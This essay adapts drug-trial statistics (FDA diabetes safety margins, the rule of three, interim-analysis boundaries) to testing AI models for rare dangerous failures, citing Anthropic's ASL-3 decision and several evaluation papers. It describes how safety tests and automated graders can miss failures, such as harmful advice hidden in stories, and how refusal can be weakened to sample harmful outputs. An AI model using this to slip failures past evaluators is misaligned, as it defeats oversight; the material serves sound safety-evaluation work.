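The best-known margins came from a scare about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug the FDA approved in 1999. In 2007 researchers pooled the results of earlier trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (interval 3% to 98%). Turner (2020) reports in *FDA’s New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* that many researchers criticised the analysis, and that the FDA's advisers voted 22 to 1 against taking the drug off the market. But the agency decided that makers of new diabetes drugs should have to study the risk of heart disease more thoroughly, because people with diabetes already have a high risk of it.

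Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease between patients on its drug and a control group. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was 1.8 or higher, the company needed more data before it could apply for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve a drug whose benefits outweighed its risks, but the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, the company generally did not need that trial.

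The guidance called for trials to include older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks, so the company could not improve its chances by testing only healthy people. The trials would probably have to last at least two years instead of the usual three to six months. An independent committee was to decide which events counted, without knowing who had taken the drug.

If the measured ratio is exactly 1, about 45 events across both groups are enough to bring the upper end below 1.8, but getting it below 1.3 takes about 224. A sensible company would plan for more events, since chance would push the measured ratio of a harmless drug above 1 about half the time. By using two margins, the FDA let patients have the drug while the company collected the rest of the evidence.

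The FDA added that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. If the ratio is 1.5 and the upper end is 1.8, *k* in the formula for the interval is 1.2. The lower end is then 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so the whole interval is above 1. The trial has ruled out an 80% increase in risk, but it has also found good evidence of an increase of at least 25%, with a best estimate of 50%. Only a large trial could produce such a narrow interval. A regulator who looked only at the upper end would approve the drug despite the evidence of harm, because the trial had measured the risk precisely.

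#### What the trials found

Companies ran many large trials to meet the margins. By 2020 none had found an increased risk of ischemic events, which are caused by reduced blood flow. Some found that the drug protected the heart. One was a 2015 trial of empagliflozin, which the FDA approved the next year for reducing deaths from heart disease in some patients with diabetes.

The FDA also changed its mind about rosiglitazone. It restricted the drug in 2010, lifted the prescribing restrictions in 2013 after researchers re-examined a large trial, and ended its special risk programme in 2015. Turner argues that the agency had by then come to see the 2007 analysis as wrong. He has a stake in that conclusion because he testified at the time that the analysis deserved no weight, but the FDA's actions support it.

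The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 rules and stopped asking every new diabetes drug to meet the same margin. The agency's advisers had wanted safety data on more than one kind of heart problem, and further trials to depend on whether a particular drug showed warning signs. The draft instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, including 1,500 patients who take it for a year or more, and minimum numbers of patients who are over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. The agency can still ask a company to rule out a particular level of risk where there is a specific concern.

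The margins were useful even though they never caught a dangerous drug. The FDA (2020) described the results as reassuring for millions of patients, and without the trials doctors might not have learned that some of the drugs protect the heart. Companies may also have abandoned risky drugs early because they expected them to fail the trials. The FDA had a good reason to relax the rule after a decade of favourable results, but an AI company has less reason to do so after a run of safe releases, because each new model is usually more capable than the ones that passed.

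### "We found nothing" and "we ruled it out"

A company can truthfully say it found no dangerous ability even if it tested poorly for only one afternoon. To rule the ability out, it needs a test that a model with the ability would very probably pass, thorough elicitation, and a score clearly below the threshold.

Anthropic distinguished rule-out tests from rule-in tests in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a rule-out test, the company gives the model a task that any model above the threshold should manage, so a poor score shows that the model is below it. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so the task is harder and usually involves a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

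A single rule-out test can be enough if the task is a necessary step towards the harm, because a model that cannot help with that step cannot help with the whole attack. But experts have to agree on which steps are necessary. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and some experts it surveyed thought people overstate the importance of hands-on skill.

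Rule-out tests also stop working as models improve. On the virology questions with images, Anthropic's threshold was the average score of human experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had already beaten it, so the test could not rule out anything for the new models. Both new models passed a test of 33 questions about biological weapons, beating the experts on 17, well short of the threshold of 27. However, Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

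A low score may also come from a broken test. The FDA describes a similar problem with trials that aim to show a new drug is about as good as an old one. If the two drugs perform alike, both may have worked in that trial, or neither may have. Likewise, if a new model scores no higher than its predecessor on a dangerous task, both may lack the ability, or the software around the test may have stopped both from showing it. Testers can check by including a model that they know has the ability. If that model also scores badly, the test can't show that the new model lacks the ability.

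In its two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as needing more evidence. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither task ruled the ability out for either model. Anthropic said only that it believed Sonnet 4 was below the 80% threshold, which is a weaker finding than ruling the ability out.

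### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

In May 2025 Anthropic put Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company did this because it could not "clearly rule out" that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not found that it was.

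In Anthropic's human trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25% (±13 points). People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63% (±13 points), which was 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's analysis had found that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

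Opus 4 passed on the measured figure alone, but the groups were small. By a rough calculation, the upper end for the factor is about 4.4 if the margins are 95% intervals, or about 3.6 if they describe how much individual scores varied. Either way, the trial could not exclude a factor above 2.8. Some evidence did favor a pass, since every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic noted that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying one out. But Anthropic called the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

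The same calculation makes Sonnet 4 a closer case than Anthropic's decision suggests. Its measured factor was 1.70, with an upper end of about 3.0 on the first reading of the margins and 2.5 on the second. Anthropic released it under the lower ASL-2 standard, based on both the trial and the judgment of outside experts, who found it about as helpful as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less helpful than Opus 4. That decision may well have been right, but the trial alone did not clearly show that it was.

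Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two further reasons for acting early. The company wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them. After Sonnet 3.7 showed some improvement on weapons-related tasks, Anthropic had decided to use the safeguards on its next frontier model. They included classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

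This rule gives a company an incentive to test well, because poor testing leaves it uncertain and uncertainty now brings extra safeguards. The rule also suits cases where unnecessary safeguards do little harm. Here, the classifiers added moderate computing costs and blocked some legitimate requests, but most customers could use the model as before. OpenAI made a similar "cannot rule out" finding about a model in August 2026.

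Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for the next standard, ASL-4, which concerns help for moderately resourced state programmes. Outsiders could check only part of this claim because Anthropic kept some of its thresholds and results secret as sensitive. It also described its work on that kind of threat as preliminary. The "cannot rule out" rule is hardest to follow at this level, because a company that cannot rule out an ability for which it lacks adequate safeguards cannot release the model under the rule.

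### A worked example with a margin

A company can apply the diabetes method to a model and its predecessor. Anthropic sent its models tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests and counted the harmful answers. Sonnet 3.7 gave harmful answers to 1.04% of the requests (±0.22 points), and Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards did so for 1.24% (±0.27 points). Anthropic said Opus 4's rate was well within the older model's margin of error. This means Anthropic found no clear increase, but the result doesn't rule one out.

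To get a verdict, borrow the FDA's two margins. The new model passes if the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio is below 1.3. It passes with further testing if the upper end is between 1.3 and 1.8, and it fails if the upper end is 1.8 or higher. The ratio for Opus 4 with safeguards is 1.24/1.04, or 1.19. Treating the published margins as 95% intervals,

*k* ≈ exp(√((0.27/1.24)² + (0.22/1.04)²)) ≈ 1.35

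so the interval runs from 1.19/1.35 to 1.19 × 1.35, or from about 0.88 to 1.62. The data are consistent with a model that is slightly safer than its predecessor and with one that gives 60% more harmful answers. The verdict is a pass with further testing.

| Model | Harmful answers | Ratio to Sonnet 3.7 | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards | 1.57% | 1.51 | 1.14 to 2.01 | Fail |
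| Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | 1.24% | 1.19 | 0.88 to 1.62 | Pass with further testing |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.01% | 0.97 | 0.71 to 1.33 | Pass with further testing |
| Sonnet 4, if four times as many requests gave the same rates | 1.01% | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.13 | Pass |

Sonnet 4 gave slightly fewer harmful answers than its predecessor but narrowly missed a full pass because the test was too small. Testing four times as many requests would halve the published margins of error and resolve Sonnet 4's result in its favor. But if the rate for Opus 4 with safeguards stayed the same, its interval in the larger test would run from about 1.02 to 1.39, which would be evidence of a small real increase. Because the models answered the same requests, analysts could probably get narrower intervals from the existing data by comparing the answers request by request. Checking the results repeatedly while a model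 is still changing would require a further correction.

These verdicts only illustrate the method, since Anthropic never adopted the FDA's margins. Most of the harmful answers came from requests where the model had missed the bad intent. A 60% increase in such answers may do little damage, but the same increase in usable help with a pathogen could be intolerable. A company should therefore set a separate margin for each kind of harm before it sees the scores, based on an estimate of how much harm the extra failures would do.

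A pass with further testing also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The FDA could require a drug company to run the second trial, but an AI company mostly has to hold itself to its promise to keep testing. Such a pass makes little sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot take the model back if the further tests go badly.

Comparing each model only with the one before it also lets risk build up. If each of five successive models is 1.3 times as likely as the last to give a harmful answer, the fifth is about 3.7 times as likely to do so as the model the company started with. The company can prevent this by also comparing every new model with the same earlier model.

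## Sizing a test for rare failures

The models in the last example gave harmful answers to about one request in a hundred, so testers had plenty of failures to count. The failures that matter most for a release decision are far rarer, and a test of ordinary size will probably find none. If it finds none, the company still needs to know how high the failure rate could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests. A randomly chosen request goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent requests all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

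(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 clean tests it gives an upper limit of 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. They did so because some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications and might take that to mean there was no risk.

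The 3 in the 3/*n* bound comes from choosing a 5% error rate. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses 2.5%, the usual rate in drug trials, which makes the bound about 3.7/*n*. With a 1% error rate (99% confidence), it is about 4.6/*n*.

A company that insists on a perfect score will also block many acceptable models. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 requests, and 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to meet it. A model that fails once in 30,000 requests fails a third as often as the limit allows, yet it would pass that test only 37% of the time. With about 78,000 requests, the company could allow up to three failures at the same level of confidence, and the same model would pass about 74% of the time. The company has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts.

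### What drug regulators settle for

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), better known as ICH E1, is a guideline shared by European, American and Japanese regulators for drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. Under the guideline, a company follows at least 100 patients for a year. If none has a serious reaction, the company can be reasonably sure that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year.

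The company also treats 300 to 600 patients for six months, which is enough to detect delayed reactions that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. Counting shorter treatments, about 1,500 people take the drug before approval. If a reaction appears in none of them, the rule of three puts its rate below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Under the guideline, trials are therefore not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A harm at that rate would be absent from a group of 1,500 about 22% of the time. If one or two cases did appear, researchers would often struggle to tell whether the drug had caused them.

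Regulators may accept fewer than 1,500 patients or want more. Japan accepted as few as 500 because it required postmarketing surveillance. Regulators may want more than 1,500 if animal studies or related drugs point to a particular danger, as happened with the rotavirus vaccines in the next section. They may also want more if the drug's benefit is small, or if only a fraction of the people treated will benefit, as with some preventive treatments for healthy people. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) adds that companies usually test drugs for life-threatening diseases on fewer people, and that no set of trials before approval could be large enough to detect every safety problem.

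Regulators can accept this because a rare drug reaction usually harms one patient at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug once they notice a pattern. An AI company has less reason to accept it, since one bad answer could contribute to harming many people, and a model receives far more requests than a drug has patients.

### From patients to requests

The most widely used models receive billions of requests a day. The table applies the rule of three to a billion requests.

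| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ten thousand prompts is a respectable size for a safety test, but even if none of them produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 300,000 per billion prompts. To bound the rate at one in a billion, a company would need to run about three billion prompts without a failure, which is roughly as many as the model would handle in a full deployment.

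Testers can get a much lower bound on failures if they know which requests are dangerous. Suppose that only 1 request in 10,000 asks for help with something dangerous and that the model can fail only on those. A billion requests then contain 100,000 dangerous ones. If the company runs all 10,000 of its tests on dangerous requests and finds no failures, the 0.03% bound means at most 30 failures per billion requests instead of 300,000. This lower figure is valid only if the 1-in-10,000 share is right and harmless-looking requests really are harmless, and the approach doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of.

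For those, OpenAI has tried sampling ordinary traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They also calculated how common a new kind would have to be for a search of about 700,000 real conversations to find it. They assumed that the search would reliably notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The threshold they report is about 0.00286%, or 20 in 700,000, so these stricter conditions turn the rule of three into something like a rule of twenty. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations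 would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; its chance of appearing is about 10%.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Direct counting ignores how close each prompt came to producing a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to make forecasts for far more prompts than they test.

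The first step is to estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that the model's answer is bad. This can be done by running the same prompt many times and counting the bad answers. It takes less compute to choose one specific bad answer and calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Many prompts that look safe have a small but nonzero probability of failure.

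Next, they convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the tiny values. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

ln(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative because high scores are rare. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues argue that these scores should follow the one with a straight tail.

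Finally, they extend the line. Among *n* prompts, the worst should be roughly the 1-in-*n* prompt, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting the score back into a probability gives the forecast.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth worst has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a bad answer and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrank by a third when the prompts became ten times rarer, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again at each further tenfold step. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then produce a bad answer about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60. Asking each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no bad answers.

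#### How far off the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and compared them with the results for much larger samples. The table gives the average error as a multiple, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The baseline is a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

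| Forecast | Prompts tested | Prompts forecast | Average error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | about 47 | about 235 |
| Share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | Share among all prompts | about 6 to 7 | about 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | about 19 | about 330 |

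Larger tests reduced the average error in forecasts for the worst prompt from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. These forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average of 47 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The errors that could lead to a false pass are forecasts that are too low, which made up 34% of the total, compared with 72% for the baseline.

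The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that is closer to what a company would want to know. The researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, partly because the probabilities were much larger. Forecasts of whether any prompt would fail more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

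These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked it at that scale, and a small error in the slope of the line causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. The slope also depends on only ten prompts, so another random sample could give a noticeably different forecast. I would be wary of a release rule that treated such a forecast like a measured bound. Because errors of a factor of 20 are normal, a forecast slightly below the company's limit is weak evidence for release, though a forecast above the limit is a good reason to hold the model back and investigate.

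### Making a rare answer common

Asking each prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer samples. It first shows why repeated sampling matters, using 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, on five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

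These percentages matter even if the models usually refuse, because a user can ask again. If a request succeeds 1 time in 1,000, somebody who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

To estimate such small probabilities cheaply, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern in its internal activity that goes with refusal. They draw answers from this version, which misbehaves often, and then correct for the fact that the real model would seldom have given those answers. If *q* is the probability of an answer *x* under the unsafe version and *p* is its probability under the real model, each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. The estimate from *k* samples is

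(1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful answers.

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it 1 time in 10. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer should appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 samples, which matches the real model's rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the tester would see no failures about 95% of the time.

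The unsafe version must not differ too much from the real one. If it mostly gives harmful answers that the real model would almost never give, nearly all the samples get almost no weight and the estimate depends on the few with large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the opening of each answer and have the real model finish it. They use a tenth of the requests to find the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

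This method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it is convincing down to rates of around 1 in 1,000 and weaker below that. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated chance of a harmful answer of about 1 in a million, but a reworded version had a 19% chance. A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the same question in other words, so testers need to sample many wordings as well as many answers.

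Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test because they split the requests at random, so most requests in the second group were similar to some in the first. But their method can estimate the chance of any harmful answer, instead of one particular sentence, with a manageable amount of computation. Jones and colleagues had no such estimate, and a company could combine the two methods.

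Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so a company can use it on its own models but outside testers usually cannot. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, so it is unclear how much the savings would shrink for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### Searching where failures cluster

Other methods concentrate on the prompts instead of the answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million ordinary runs. To find a way to use fewer, they studied school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The errors were far from random, and in three of the problems a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a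 model's mistakes. One model, for example, made most of its mistakes when a certain fraction was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues' program starts with random versions, records which values produce errors, and draws those values more often in the next round. It then reweights the results as in importance sampling. This cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. But the program can't improve its sampling until it has found some failures. They left out the combinations of model and problem in which errors were too rare to study, and a safety tester whose test found no failures has the same problem.

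Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get around this by estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages. Their method needs a graded measure of how bad an answer is, such as length for runaway answers. Suppose 1 prompt in 10 produces an answer of over 1,000 words, 1 in 10 of those produces over 2,000, and 1 in 10 of those produces over 4,000. The chance of an answer of over 4,000 words is then 1 in 1,000, but no stage has to find anything rarer than 1 in 10. At each stage, the program generates more prompts by making small changes to those that have produced the worst answers so far.

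Eshra and colleagues got estimates from as few as 200 runs, without access to the weights, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they studied overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not otherwise dangerous. It is harder to judge when an answer is partway towards helping with a weapon. A program also assembles their prompts from a mathematical distribution over word fragments. They warn that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

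### When the test prompts are the wrong sample

The rule of three requires independent draws. Ten thousand prompts may amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests if somebody wrote 100 originals and a program produced 100 variants of each. If results for variants of the same original have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction for clustered samples makes the set equivalent to about 917 independent prompts. The bound then rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%, or 3.3 million failures in a billion requests. If all the variants of an original succeed or fail together, the set is equivalent to only 100 prompts and the bound is 3%. Attackers who adapt violate the independence assumption more severely, as a later section discusses.

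The prompts must also resemble those that people will send after release. Jones and colleagues assume this, and Williams and colleagues warn that their estimates hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled. If a new feature attracts a kind of request that was absent from the test and makes up 1% of later traffic, a clean test result would place no limit on failures among those requests. There could be up to 10 million such failures in every billion requests, and more testing on the old prompts would not lower that number. Williams and colleagues also found that differences between the test software and the real product could matter more than changes in traffic. Their worst forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because of those differences.

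### When the grader misses failures

Somebody also has to recognise a failure. People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have another language model grade them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how the grader's mistakes distort the measured rate. If the grader misses a fraction *m* of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of good answers, then

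flagged rate = true rate × (1 − *m*) + (1 − true rate) × *f*.

Suppose a grader misses 5% of failures and never raises a false alarm. If it flags nothing in *n* tests, the flagged rate is below 3/*n*, so the true rate is below 3/(0.95*n*), or about 3.16/*n*. After 10,000 tests, the bound on failures in a billion requests rises from 300,000 to about 316,000. The company could bring the bound back down to 300,000 by running about 526 more tests. Even a grader that missed half of all failures would only double the bound.

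That calculation assumes that the grader misses failures at random, which is unlikely. Suppose that 1 failure in 20 is dangerous advice hidden in a story, and that the grader misses all of these and nothing else. Its overall miss rate is still 5%. If the company then trains a new model until the grader finds no more failures, the training may have removed only the obvious ones. The new model could fail on 1% of requests, which is 10 million in a billion, and still get a perfect score however long the test ran.

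Real graders do seem to miss particular kinds of failure. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 answers that an automated grader had judged. They found that it had missed 26 violations, mostly or entirely subtle harms. The false negative rate of 9.6% reported in the paper is the share of all 270 answers. The other published figures imply about 194 violations in total, so the grader missed about 13% of them. If the misses were random, that would raise the bound to about 346,000 failures in a billion requests. Since they were concentrated among subtle harms, the bound for those harms could be much higher.

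False alarms cause a different problem when failures are rare. Suppose that a model fails once in 100,000 requests and the grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000. Among a million answers there are about 10 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. Lee and colleagues give a formula for removing the expected errors:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

The formula works well for common failures. For rare ones, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in *f* can make the result badly wrong. Testers also have to estimate *m* and *f* from human-labelled answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which is still far too wide for measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000.

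It is usually better to have people read every flagged answer. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, because nobody reads the answers that the grader passed. To measure the misses, testers can give the grader a set of known failures. By the same rule of three, if the grader catches all 60 failures in a set, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of failures like those. They need a separate set of 60 for each kind of failure they care about, including the subtle ones.

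## Testing a model that changes between tests

The calculations so far assume one large test of one finished model. In practice, a lab tests many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. It finds failures, trains the model to avoid them or adds a filter, and tests the result. Most of these fixes probably improve the model, but every new test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck.

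If a model is too dangerous to release but has a 10% chance of passing any one test, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests (1 − 0.9⁵). With a stricter test that such a model passes only 2.5% of the time, the chance over five attempts is still 12%. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the engineers may sincerely believe that the last patch fixed the problem. A reader who sees only the final result cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

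The problem arises because the model has to pass only one of the five tests. If the lab required it to pass all five, the dangerous model would get through 1 time in 100,000, but a good model that passes each test 90% of the time would get through only 59% of the time.

### Looking at a trial before it ends

Drug companies have a similar problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. Suppose a company checks the results of a 1,000-patient trial after every 200 patients. It stops and declares success if any check meets the usual standard, which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of meeting in a single test. With five checks, a useless drug passes about 7.1% of the time. This is less than the 12% for five separate tests because each check includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

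The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each interim analysis, so that the total error stays at 2.5%. The two classic sets of stopping boundaries date from the 1970s. Stuart Pocock's applies the same strict standard at every analysis. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's is extremely strict at first and becomes less so as data accumulate. The table gives the one-sided significance threshold for each of five equally spaced analyses.

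| Share of patients | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.79% | 0.00025% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 0.79% | 0.063% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0.79% | 0.42% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.79% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 0.79% | 2.1% |
| Chance that a useless drug passes at some look | 7.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Pocock's boundary stops a trial of a very good drug sooner than the O'Brien–Fleming boundary does, but its standard for the final result is stricter. A final p-value of 1.5% would pass in a trial with no early looks but fails under Pocock's boundary. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary's final standard is almost the usual one, so a company loses little by using it if the trial runs to completion.

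Both boundaries assume that the company fixes the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this requirement. Alpha is the permitted error rate, here 2.5%. Before the trial, the company chooses a formula for how much alpha it may have spent by the time it has any given share of the data. A formula that approximates O'Brien–Fleming spends about 0.15 percentage points by the halfway mark, while one that approximates Pocock spends about 1.55. If a committee meets late and sees 55% of the data instead of 50%, the formula still gives the right boundary. The company may also add a look, as long as the results so far did not prompt it.

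### Changing a trial midway

Some trials can be changed partway through as well as stopped early. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. It covers only changes that the protocol sets out in advance and that follow an interim analysis, such as enlarging the trial, dropping one of two doses or restricting enrolment to the patients most likely to benefit. Before the first patient enrols, the company should specify the number and timing of the interim analyses, the possible changes, the rule it expects to follow and the method of analysis.

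If a company changes the size of a clinical trial because of the effect measured so far, then analyses the data as though the size had been fixed from the start, the false positive rate can more than double. A trial that stops early for success also exaggerates the benefit on average, because it tends to stop when the data are unusually good. Choosing the best of several doses at an interim analysis, or the best of several model checkpoints, exaggerates the measured benefit in the same way.

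The people who apply these rules have to see the results, so a firewall separates them from the people running the trial. Under the FDA draft, an independent committee reviews the interim data, which a separate statistical group prepares. The company normally receives only a recommendation, such as to continue or to enrol a certain number of patients. Doctors who heard that a drug was doing badly might recruit different patients or lose interest, and no later analysis could correct for that. Even the recommendation can reveal results, because if the new trial size depends on the measured effect, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the effect from the size. The draft therefore suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, or keeping the exact formula in a confidential document.

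E20 is still a draft. ICH endorsed it in June 2025, and the FDA issued it for comment that September, marked "Not for implementation". Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that the industry generally praised the draft but objected that companies would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one. The extra justification seems reasonable, since an adaptive trial can go wrong in more ways. The final guideline that members adopted at ICH's June 2026 assembly was an annex on good clinical practice, not E20, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. The next assembly was due on 17 and 18 November. Until members adopt a final version of E20, existing regional guidance remains valid, including the FDA's from 2019.

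#### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian methods offer another way to handle repeated looks. An analyst begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for how well the drug works, and updates it with the trial data to get a posterior. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, describes the usual rule for success as

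Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*,

where *d* is the drug's true effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and *c* is the required probability.

The company can choose *c* by simulating many trials of a useless drug and adjusting *c* until only 2.5% of them succeed. If the prior fairly represents what people knew beforehand, the company and the agency can instead treat the posterior as the actual probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, they decide whether a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work is low enough. The draft also allows rules that minimise the expected loss from approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one, the same logic as the break-even rule.

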